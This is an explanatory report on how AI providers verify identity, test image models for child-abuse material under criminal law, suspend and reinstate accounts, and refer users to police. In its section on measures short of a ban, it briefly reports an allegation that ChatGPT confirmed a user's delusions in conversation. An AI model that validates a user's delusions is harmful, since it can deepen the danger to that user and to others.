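OpenAI asks for more in Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security researchers capabilities it withholds from ordinary accounts. Individuals must pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" check like those banks carry out, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device used to log in. The key is useful because an identity check at the application stage doesn't show who later logs in. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply. Organisations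 apply separately and describe their professional use. OpenAI does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse, according to its *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber*.

According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may ask a customer for identification when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. The customer needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A business also gives its registration details. Persona, an outside identity-checking company, holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them there when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

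A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 allows Anthropic to ask for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry, but it is unclear how many people this affects. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported a spokesperson as saying that the policy applied only to a small group whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal. Anthropic's help page lists broader reasons for checks. The company had not said what share of users would face one, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

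### What identity checks gain and cost

A provider that knows a user's legal name has a better chance of keeping that person out after a ban, and if it refers the case to the police, they know whom to look for. Some people may also behave better when they aren't anonymous. But an identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do, since a person planning an attack may have a valid passport and no criminal record.

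Providers can also use identity checks for purposes other than preventing harm. Osawa points out in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that the checks could help Anthropic enforce its ban on customers in China. The co-founder of a Beijing start-up told Osawa that he lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shortly after the company announced the checks, though the timing alone does not show that the checks were the cause.

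People without the right documents may lose access even if they are harmless. Both companies reject expired documents and digital IDs stored on a phone, and OpenAI accepts documents only from countries on its list. Automated checks also make mistakes with valid documents. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, CHENCHAOHSUN blamed a failed check on software that had read a document in the wrong language. CHENCHAOHSUN was told that support staff could not reset the check or allow another attempt, though the organisation could keep using the models it already had. This is one person's account, and OpenAI now says that some users may be able to retry or appeal, but it still does not allow staff to override a result or give further details of a decision.

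Other people have documents but have good reasons not to show them. If a conversation is tied to a legal name, someone who wants advice about leaving a violent partner or reporting an employer's fraud may not ask for it. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and does not train models on it. A court or government may still be able to demand the data.

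Thieves may also want the ID images. In October 2025 Discord said that an attack on a contractor might have exposed the government ID photos of about 70,000 users. Because Persona holds the images, a thief who breaks into Anthropic's systems will not find passports beside conversations, but holding them makes Persona, which serves many companies, a more attractive target. The Miami Herald noted that a user can change a stolen password but not a face. It also reported that Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the documents, and that Anthropic's spokesperson did not say when they are deleted. Roblox, another Persona customer, says it deletes users' images immediately after processing.

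The case for checking identity is strongest where few people need a capability that could do a lot of damage, as with OpenAI's cyber programme. Most of its members are professionals who can give their name and explain why they need access. Checking everyone would mean collecting documents from a huge number of harmless people to hinder a few harmful ones. The case for Anthropic's use of checks in appeals is somewhere in between, because it affects fewer people, but some of them will have done nothing wrong and may have to hand over a passport and a face scan to correct the company's mistake.

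### Testing for images that developers may not make

Criminal law also limits what developers can find out about their own models. Governments and the public expect developers to stop image models from producing CSAM. Developers normally test a safeguard by red teaming, in which testers act as malicious users and try to get past it. But in the United States it is illegal to generate CSAM intentionally, even as a test, so a tester who succeeded could be committing a crime.

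Kale and colleagues describe what US law allows developers, reporting hotlines and the police to do with CSAM. Developers generally may not possess it or train models on it. They can get hashes of known images, and in limited cases they may be able to train detection software on numerical summaries of material found on their own services. Hotlines may hold CSAM but may not generate it to test a model. The police may hold it and generate it for testing, but they might lack the money or the technical skill.

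Developers therefore test with harmless substitutes or avoid such testing. In one experiment, Kale and colleagues trained image models on separate pictures of blond people and of people wearing glasses. The models could then produce blond people wearing glasses, though no training picture showed both. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports a similar preliminary result from the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles. After her team's filter had removed about 94% of the pictures of children from the training data, a model could still produce a child wearing glasses. These experiments suggest that cleaning the training data may not be enough to prevent a model from producing CSAM, but they cannot show whether a developer's own model would refuse a real request for it.

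In September 2025, Mithani reported that no US federal law protected companies or researchers who wanted to test for this. Arkansas exempts such testing from its law on possession, but a state cannot protect anyone from federal prosecution. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, has called for Congress to create a narrow safe harbour. The Justice Department could instead promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security research in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. Offenders might pose as testers, so Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a particular company's employees and contractors. She has met resistance in Washington from people who see a safe harbour as a favour to big technology companies.

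Britain has gone further, but its exemption depends on regulations that the government appears not to have made by early December 2026. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, allows those regulations to give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including making indecent images of children, and to attach conditions and penalties to an authorisation. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove CSAM from the internet, as possible testers. Until the government makes the regulations, section 111 gives developers in Britain no protection.

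The same Act creates an offence of making or supplying a tool designed to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years, though that provision was not in force when the testing power began. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The testing power would also let the government authorise organisations to possess such tools so they can study them.

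The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that helped shape the testing law, expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* also warns that testing a model before release cannot fully prevent misuse. Offenders can adapt an open-weight model on their own computers after it has passed every test, and the developer will not see them do it.

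## When can a provider suspend an account, and what is the user owed?

Providers close accounts on a large scale. Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). A provider's right to close an account is rarely in doubt, but what it owes the user depends on where the user lives, which part of the service they used and whether a government was behind the decision.

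### The contract and the good-faith immunity

The power to suspend comes mainly from the contract. Anyone who opens an account accepts terms that let the company withdraw the service. Anthropic may warn, suspend or terminate users who break its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on supported regions. A ban doesn't imply that the user was dangerous, because the reasons listed in Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* include opening an account from a country where the company doesn't offer its service.

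Consumer law sets some limits. Under a 1993 EU directive, a term may be unfair if it lets a business end an open-ended contract without either reasonable notice or serious grounds. American courts are more likely to enforce the terms as written, and a user who loses a monthly subscription has little money to recover.

In the United States, a provider may also be able to rely on section 230(c)(2), which protects services from liability when they restrict objectionable material in good faith, but it is uncertain how well this applies to AI services. Reason reports that Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote section 230, believes the immunity does not cover a chatbot's own output. He was discussing the better-known clause, (c)(1), which protects a service from liability for information that someone else provides. Clause (c)(2) does not say who must have created the material (U.S. Congress,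 *47 USCS § 230*), so a provider that blocks its own model's answers has a better argument under it than under (c)(1).

Closing an account is harder to fit into either clause. The good-faith clause protects restrictions on "access to or availability of material", but a ban removes the whole service, including the person's harmless uses of it. Courts have also applied (c)(1) to takedowns because they treat removing a post as a publisher's decision, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* explains. But a chatbot company doesn't publish its users' private conversations. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* said that courts had not yet settled how the section applies to generative features. A federal court in California ruled in 2024 that a website keeps its immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate other people's content, but that is different from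 suspending the users of the AI itself.

In practice, then, AI providers depend more on their contracts than on the immunity. Neither gives the user any right to a fair procedure.

### When the state is behind the suspension

The First Amendment and the US Constitution's guarantee of due process restrict the government, but not a private company acting on its own behalf. OpenAI can therefore close an account because it dislikes what the user wrote without violating the user's constitutional rights. The government can't take away a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government.

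That changes when the state demands the suspension. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had hinted at prosecution to pressure distributors to stop selling books it disliked. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it held that officials may try to persuade private firms but may not coerce them into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Persuasion is hard to distinguish from coercion, and users often can't show that a company acted because of official pressure rather than its own rules. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case about pressure on social media companies, lost because they couldn't show this.

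A Californian court has ordered an AI provider to keep a user's account blocked. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman accused her former boyfriend of using ChatGPT to write fake psychological reports about her and to encode a death threat. Her complaint says that OpenAI's software banned him in August 2025 for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". OpenAI upheld the ban on appeal, then restored the account the next day and apologised. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the suit attributes the reversal to a safety team member who reviewed the account and decided that the suspension was a mistake. Police arrested the man in January 2026 on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat.

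By April a criminal court had ordered his release on procedural grounds, and OpenAI had agreed to suspend his accounts. On 13 April a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep them suspended until a hearing on 6 May. The man was not a party to the case and nobody represented him, though OpenAI's lawyers raised his free-speech rights. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) argues that OpenAI could have suspended the accounts on its own without any First Amendment problem, but that a court order raises a serious one, particularly when the judge has not heard from the person affected. The post accepts that an emergency order might still be justified when another court has found the person both criminal and seriously unwell.

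Users who have done nothing wrong can also lose access because of a government order. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for everyone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A customer's complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, which is too little time to establish the nationality of millions of people. The customer, Legion LegalTech, had built its product on Fable 5 and sued the government, not Anthropic, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

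Legion knew whom to sue because the order was public. If a provider closes an account after an official privately asks it to, the user may never learn that the state was involved. This is one reason to require even private companies to give users notice and reasons.

### The father and the Google account

The best-known case of a wrongful suspension predates ChatGPT. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* reported on a San Francisco father, Mark, who had photographed his small son's swollen genitals in February 2021 because a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where Google's software flagged them. Two days after he took the photos, Google disabled his account. He lost his email, his family photos and, because Google was also his mobile carrier, his phone number.

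Mark appealed and explained the infection. Google rejected the appeal without giving a reason. It had also reported him, and the police obtained the contents of his account with a warrant. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but couldn't reach Mark because his phone and email no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report, but the account stayed closed. Google stood by its decision and told Hill that it had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought this was probably a family moment he had filmed.

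A person cleared by the police may still have broken a company's rules, which can be stricter than the criminal law, so Google could reasonably have reached its own view. But Mark had to answer an accusation without knowing its details, the reviewers worked for the company accusing him, and his only other recourse was to go to court.

### The elements of fair procedure

The Digital Services Act (DSA; European Union, 2022) legally requires most of the protections that Mark lacked, though some of the requirements apply only to certain kinds of service. OpenAI describes its general practice in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own on its appeals page.

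| Element | DSA | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Article 14, all intermediary services | Yes | Yes |
| Prior warning | Article 23, platforms, for people who often post manifestly illegal content | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Notice with reasons | Article 17, hosting services | "May" notify the user with reasons | No promise of reasons on its appeals page |
| Chance to answer | Article 20, platforms; free, for at least six months | Appeal by email or through support | Appeal form |
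| Human decision | Article 20, platforms, when deciding a complaint | Staff "may" review flagged content | Safeguards staff "can" investigate |
| Independent appeal | Article 21, platforms; outcome not binding | None in its general policy | None on its appeals page |
| Restoration | Article 20, platforms, without undue delay | Yes, if the appeal succeeds | Yes, if the appeal succeeds |

Published rules let people know in advance what they may lose an account for. A provider can keep its detection thresholds secret and still tell a novelist whether its ban on violent content covers fiction. Article 14 also requires companies to enforce their rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard to users' fundamental rights. EU law therefore gives users, in a private contract, some of the protection that American law gives them only against the state.

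Under Article 17 the company must give the user a statement of reasons by the time the suspension starts. The statement must include the facts the company relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automation and the ways to contest the decision. The duty applies only when the company objects to content that the user provided, so it may not cover a ban for using the service from an unsupported country. It also doesn't apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", such as spam.

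Providers usually suspend an account before the user has a chance to respond. This is defensible if delay would be dangerous and the review is quick. On its appeals page, Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch. A slow review may harm a programmer whose work depends on the account as much as a wrong decision would.

Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars fully automated ones, but it doesn't prevent software from imposing the original ban. The EU's data protection law may restrict automated bans, since it limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Whether losing access to a chatbot counts as significant will vary from user to user.

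An independent appeal matters most after the company has reviewed its own decision and refused to change it. Under Article 21, the user can choose a certified outside body to hear the dispute at little or no cost, and that body normally has 90 days to decide. The company doesn't have to follow the decision, but it pays the fees if the user wins.

A provider that restores an account should also address any losses from the suspension, such as lost files, months of paid service the user couldn't use, or missed deadlines. Anthropic lets banned consumers export their data without having to ask, although it may limit the export depending on the violation. Offering this costs a provider little and would have spared Mark a good deal of trouble.

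Whether a chatbot user can claim all these rights depends on how the DSA classifies the service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service for its users' prompts, which would bring ordinary chats under Article 17 and the reporting duty in Article 18. Articles 20, 21 and 23 apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also make users' content available to the public. Private chats don't meet that test, but custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share, generally do if their makers publish them. Someone who loses an account over a published GPT would therefore have a clearer right to an outside appeal than someone who loses one over a private conversation.

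On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, calling it a "hybrid service", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess the risks the service creates, including risks to fundamental rights, and submit to independent audits. But *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the chat function has not been designated in its own right. The Digital Services Act's articles on appeals apply to platforms, not search engines, so the designation alone gives a banned user no new way to appeal.

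OpenAI and Anthropic describe their own position under the EU Digital Services Act cautiously. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes ChatGPT among the services it covers and says that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic accepts in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that the Act covers "some aspects" of Claude.ai.

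### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic has published half-yearly counts since *Platform Security* (2025). Later figures appeared in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and that page's January 2026 edition. No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign for fairer appeals, reproduces the company's appeal figures for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as share of appeals |
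|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the latest period, bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic's page doesn't explain either change or break the bans down by reason. The company may have removed large numbers of fake accounts, started using software that makes more mistakes, become more generous on appeal, or done more than one of these.

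OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts government requests and child-safety reports but gives no worldwide total of bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes EU figures in separate data files. These need careful reading because OpenAI records warnings as suspensions of service, and a single piece of content can produce several recorded actions.

The share of appeals that succeed can overstate the share of bans that were wrong, because a platform may reverse a decision that was reasonable given what it knew at the time. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calls the share of successful appeals the nearest thing the DSA offers to "a self-graded error rate". It found that very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints they decided in the second half of 2025, with rates from about 10% at YouTube to 94% at the clothing marketplace SHEIN. SHEIN is unlikely to have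 been wrong in nine out of ten of these cases. A marketplace may well restore a listing once the seller sends a missing document.

A reversal rate can't establish how many bans were mistaken when few users appeal. At Anthropic, only about 3.5% of banned accounts led to an appeal. If those 42,000 reversals were the only mistakes, Anthropic was wrong about fewer than four bans in every thousand. If the users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, it made about 1.2 million mistakes. Spammers with hundreds of accounts probably don't bother to appeal, which suggests a lower figure, but some innocent people also don't bother or don't know that they can.

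Reversing a suspension can also be a mistake. The plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI was wrong to restore the account, but a company's statistics would still count the reversal as a decision in the user's favor. Mark's failed appeal would count as a correct ban. Both figures measure whether the company upheld its original decision.

Independent bodies decided 7,770 disputes in Maynard's data, and 85.5% went against the platform. That figure may overstate how often platforms were wrong. Maynard says the reason for it can't be determined from the data, but Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives one. The Centre, which handles many of these cases, rules for the user by default when a platform doesn't send the disputed content. Such a ruling doesn't establish whether the platform's decision was right.

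Article 15 of the DSA requires companies to report the number of decisions they reversed and, separately, indicators of the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of their automated tools. To estimate the error rate of its bans, a provider could take a random sample, including bans that nobody appealed, and have reviewers judge each case without knowing the original decision. To estimate how many dangerous users it misses, it would also have to sample accounts it never flagged, which means reading more conversations of harmless people.

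A provider can also wrongly suspend many accounts at once. On 5 June 2026 OpenAI restored access within three hours to some users it had wrongly suspended and emailed them, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notice. But in *Account Deactivated*, on OpenAI's forum, rvarella complained that people were having appeals refused without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. The reply confirmed that a fault had wrongly deactivated some accounts and told those still locked out to contact support. An appeal process that assumes every ban was deliberate will tend to reject people who were banned by mistake.

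### When notice could warn a dangerous user

Prompt notice helps innocent users, but it also alerts guilty ones that they are being watched. A fraudster might delete evidence and move to another service. A person planning violence might act sooner, or retaliate against a relative they suspect of reporting them. Banks are subject to rules against "tipping off" customers about reports to the authorities, but AI providers generally are not, so they must decide for themselves how much to tell the user.

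Suspending an account gives the user notice, because they find out at the next login. A provider that wants to keep its suspicion secret therefore has to leave the account at least partly open. This may help the police gather evidence, but the model must not keep helping with the suspected plan.

The DSA gives providers limited room to delay telling a user about a suspension. When an authority orders a provider to remove illegal content or hand over information about a user, Articles 9 and 10 let the authority decide when the user is told. Article 17 has no such exception for suspensions that the provider decides on itself. But its list of required information does not mention referrals to the police, so a provider could tell a user which rule they broke and how to appeal without revealing that it had also reported them. Article 17 requires reasons only as precise as is "reasonably possible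 under the given circumstances", which should also allow a provider to protect an informant or the workings of its software.

Delaying an explanation to the user is easiest to justify when the delay addresses a specific danger, has an end date, and has been approved by someone other than the original reviewer. Without an end date, a precautionary delay can become a ban that is never explained. Most bans involve no danger that would justify a delay. If a student's essay on terrorism triggered a filter, for example, telling the student which conversation caused the problem puts no one at risk.

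### Measures short of a ban

A provider can often reduce the danger without closing the account. OpenAI lists warnings, limits on access, blocks on sharing particular content and restrictions on custom GPTs among its options. It says it considers the severity of a violation and whether the user has broken the rules before. Under Article 23, platforms must weigh similar factors before they suspend someone for repeatedly posting illegal content, including how much of the person's activity was illegal and, where possible, their intent.

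Restricting one capability works best when the danger comes from that capability. A provider could stop a user who makes fake nudes from editing photographs of people, but still let them write essays. It could also send risky requests to a weaker model. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic said it would fall back to the older Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026). The fallback applied to types of task rather than to suspected users, but a provider could use the same method on a single account.

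The case for starting with a small restriction is strongest when software makes the first decision. If fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, as can happen when dangerous users are rare, automatic bans would mostly affect harmless people. A short pause until a person reviews the case would do each of them much less harm. But because small restrictions do less harm, companies could impose them too freely or without telling users. A user who gets worse answers and doesn't know why can't appeal. In the EU, Article 17 covers suspending a service "in whole or in part", so the duty to give reasons should extend to limits on a single capability when the provider imposes them because of what the user wrote.

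Business customers raise the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic can put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, and members whose accounts are in good standing can ask for a review. Cutting off everyone else is hard to justify if the deployer can identify and remove the person responsible, unless the deployer refuses to act or is itself the source of the misuse.

Withdrawing individual features would not address the harm in some cases. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT allegedly contributed to the harm by confirming the man's delusions in conversation, and limiting image generation or code would not have prevented that. Closing the account stops such conversations on that service, but it may also cut a disturbed person off from crisis lines the chatbot would have recommended. The provider also can no longer see what the person does next, unless they open another account, as the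 Tumbler Ridge shooter did.

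## When may a provider tell the police about a user, and what do companies do?

Suspending a dangerous user keeps them off one service but doesn't protect the people they intend to hurt, so a provider that believes a threat is real will also consider telling the police. In the United States, where the largest providers are based, the law forbids companies to disclose customers' communications, with listed exceptions. It is uncertain whether this law covers chatbots.

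### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect email and other data that people leave with a company. Its disclosure rules, in section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code, apply to companies that offer communication, storage or processing services to the public. These companies may not knowingly disclose the contents of customers' communications to anyone, or give the government other customer records, such as names and internet addresses. A user can sue a company that knowingly breaks these rules.

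Apart from the CSAM reports that the law requires, four exceptions matter to a provider that has found a worrying conversation. The main one for violence is the emergency exception, which lets a provider disclose communications to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the emergency requires disclosure without delay. The provider may disclose only what relates to the emergency.

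To use the emergency exception, a company must believe the danger exists, but it does not have to be right. In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers found no imminent plan in the Tumbler Ridge user's conversations. If the Act applied, that finding made it hard for OpenAI to rely on the exception, and its power to refer the user was less certain than it implied in its later letter to the Canadian government. The Act does not settle whose belief counts when employees disagree, as OpenAI's did.

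A provider may also disclose communications with the user's consent. Many providers' terms reserve a right to report users to the police, so a company could argue that users consented by accepting them. Courts often ask whether a reasonable user would have understood what they were agreeing to, so relying on this argument alone is risky.

Under a third ground, a provider may tell the police about a user to protect its own rights or property, even without an emergency. For example, it could report someone who pays with stolen cards or attacks its servers.

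Finally, a provider may give the police communications that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. This exception could cover a murder plan that an engineer comes across while fixing a fault, but a company that scans conversations for violence would have difficulty arguing that it found such a plan inadvertently.

These exceptions do not cover some crimes that threaten people's money but not their lives. Suppose a provider's fraud team finds a customer using the model to write messages for a romance scam. Nobody is in physical danger, the provider has lost nothing, and it found the messages by looking for them. Unless the terms count as consent, the provider can close the account but must wait for legal process before giving the police the messages or even the customer's name.

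### Does the Act cover a chatbot?

The Act covers two kinds of business that existed in 1986: services that let people send messages to each other, and services that store or process data for customers. A chatbot fits the second description better than the first, because its user is not writing to another person. The Act also protects material that a service creates by processing what the customer sent, which is a fair description of a model's reply.

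But the Act protects data at a processing service only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing to the customer and is not authorized to access it to provide other services. The terms of many consumer chatbots let the company train its models on conversations. A court could decide that such a company uses the conversations for its own purposes, so the Act does not protect them. A business customer whose contract rules out training would have a better claim to protection. The provider might therefore need an emergency to report a threat typed by that business customer, but not to report the same threat typed by a consumer.

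If the Act does not apply, no general federal privacy law does either, and the main limit on disclosure is what the provider has promised its users. Companies seem to think it prudent to follow the Act anyway. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* allows disclosure to a government in two situations: when OpenAI receives valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that there is an emergency, which the policy describes in almost the same words as the Act.

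The emergency exception was a reasonable rule for email companies, which mostly learned of an emergency when somebody outside the company told them. An AI provider, by contrast, scans conversations and forms the suspicion itself. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis drew attention to this difference in a 2026 paper on chatbot privacy. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) summarises his point that companies make these decisions privately and at scale, under a framework built for email, and reveal little about their criteria, volumes or error rates. The Act does require the attorney general to report to Congress each year on emergency disclosures to the Justice Department, including those that led to no charges, but the report doesn't cover disclosures to a county sheriff or a city police force.

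### Canada and the European Union

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, is more permissive than the American statute. A company normally needs consent to disclose personal information, but it may give information to the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. This exception covers fraud as well as violence and does not require an emergency.

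A separate Canadian exception covers emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or security. It lets the company tell anyone who needs the information, which could include the intended victim. The company must then inform the person it reported, in writing and without delay. A provider that doesn't want the user to know about a referral would have good reason to use the crime exception, which doesn't require this notice.

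Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a provider needs a legal ground for every disclosure. One ground is that the law requires the disclosure. If Article 18 of the Digital Services Act covers chatbots, its duty to report suspected threats to life therefore also gives providers the right to report them. Another ground is protecting a person's vital interests, which fits an imminent attack well.

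For less serious crimes, a provider would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests", and EU law is inconsistent on whether it can. The GDPR's preamble treats reporting a possible crime in an individual case as a legitimate interest. But in a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company cannot, in principle, use this ground to share data with the police for preventing and detecting crime, because that is unrelated to its business. The court was considering Meta's general use of personal data, so a single report about one person might still be lawful.

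Conversations about violence often include references to mental illness, and the GDPR protects health data more strictly than other personal data. The vital-interests exception for health data applies only when the person is incapable of consenting. Someone planning an attack is usually capable of consenting but unwilling, so a provider may need a more specific law before it can pass on that part of the conversation.

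### Finding the right police force

A provider with a clear right to report still has to work out whom to call. The user's internet address may not show which country they are in, because people can disguise it. The American emergency exception covers disclosure only to a governmental entity, which the Act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States. On that wording, a provider can send an urgent conversation to the FBI but not directly to a foreign police force. It can still give the foreign force the user's name and address, because the Act bans sharing such records only with American authorities.

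In one case, OpenAI's report about a user reached the Brazilian authorities through the FBI. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, relays a news report, based on the BBC, about a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the police arrested him. He spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son.

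His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Sending less protects the user's privacy, but it can also remove context that would help him. The replies might show that he was using ChatGPT to write a story, or that it had encouraged him. The case for sending only the relevant part is strong when the police urgently need to find someone, but much weaker when a prosecutor wants to use the extract as evidence.

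After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, O'Leary promised the Canadian government that OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police so that referrals would reach them quickly. If the Stored Communications Act applies, OpenAI may need the user's consent, or help from an American agency, to send conversations through those contacts.

In some countries, a direct reporting channel from AI providers to the police would be dangerous for users, because the government may treat criticism of its leaders as terrorism or the police may be known for torture. OpenAI's policy on government requests requires legal demands to be consistent with international human rights norms, but it does not apply this condition to emergencies.

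### How OpenAI's threshold changed

OpenAI still uses the words "credible" and "imminent" to describe its threshold, but it now expects less evidence. In June 2025 its reviewers looked for credible and imminent *planning*. In a notice published that August and quoted by Cheon and colleagues, OpenAI said it "may" refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm.

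By February 2026 OpenAI's test was whether a conversation showed an imminent and credible *risk*, even if the user had not discussed a target, means or timing. In April OpenAI published a version that drops the word "may" and says the company notifies the police when such a risk exists. It also describes the criteria as flexible enough to catch a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence". A potential risk is well short of a plan, and lowering the threshold makes it harder to say that each referral rests on a belief in an emergency that cannot wait, which the Stored Communications Act requires if it applies.

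In a letter of 26 February, O'Leary said that OpenAI had started refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work began before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention re-examining accounts that the company had banned under the older criteria. A provider that lowers its threshold can recheck its most serious recent bans against the new one. This would have taken OpenAI far less work than scanning more conversations, and OpenAI has said that the June 2025 case would have met the new threshold.

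### Referrals and government requests

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. It said the referrals were making a "positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo points out that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no number of arrests and no figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI linked to the Brazilian case as an example, but that referral was probably not among the 200. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he was detained around 20 June, before the third quarter began.

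OpenAI publishes counts of the requests that governments make to it for user data. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* covers the second half of 2025, and its transparency page gives totals for the first half of 2026. Non-content requests are for account details but not conversations.

| Type of request | July–December 2025 | Data disclosed | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
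| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

All three types roughly doubled or tripled in half a year. Even so, OpenAI made more referrals in three months than it received demands for content in the previous six months. If most referrals include at least part of a conversation, the police now get ChatGPT conversations more often through OpenAI's referrals than through their own demands.

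In late 2025 the authorities sent OpenAI ten emergency requests for data, saying that life was in danger, and it disclosed data once. Some of the requests may have concerned people who had no account. OpenAI examines emergency claims from the police, but when it decides for itself that there is an emergency, nobody outside the company reviews that decision before it discloses the data.

OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports to the national CSAM tip line in the first half of 2026. Violence referrals are rare by comparison, which might be expected because they require a person to judge what someone else is likely to do.

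OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing error rates or a breakdown of referrals by country. To calculate an error rate, it would need the police to report how often they found a real danger.

In October, OpenAI also announced measures short of a referral. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI has not defined the warning signs that will trigger these measures.

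### What six companies tell their users

Cheon and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of companies' public policies so far. They asked when a company is justified in giving the state a private conversation that the state hasn't requested, and how much companies disclose about when they would do this. In October 2026 they collected 27 documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, including privacy policies, terms of use and safety notices.

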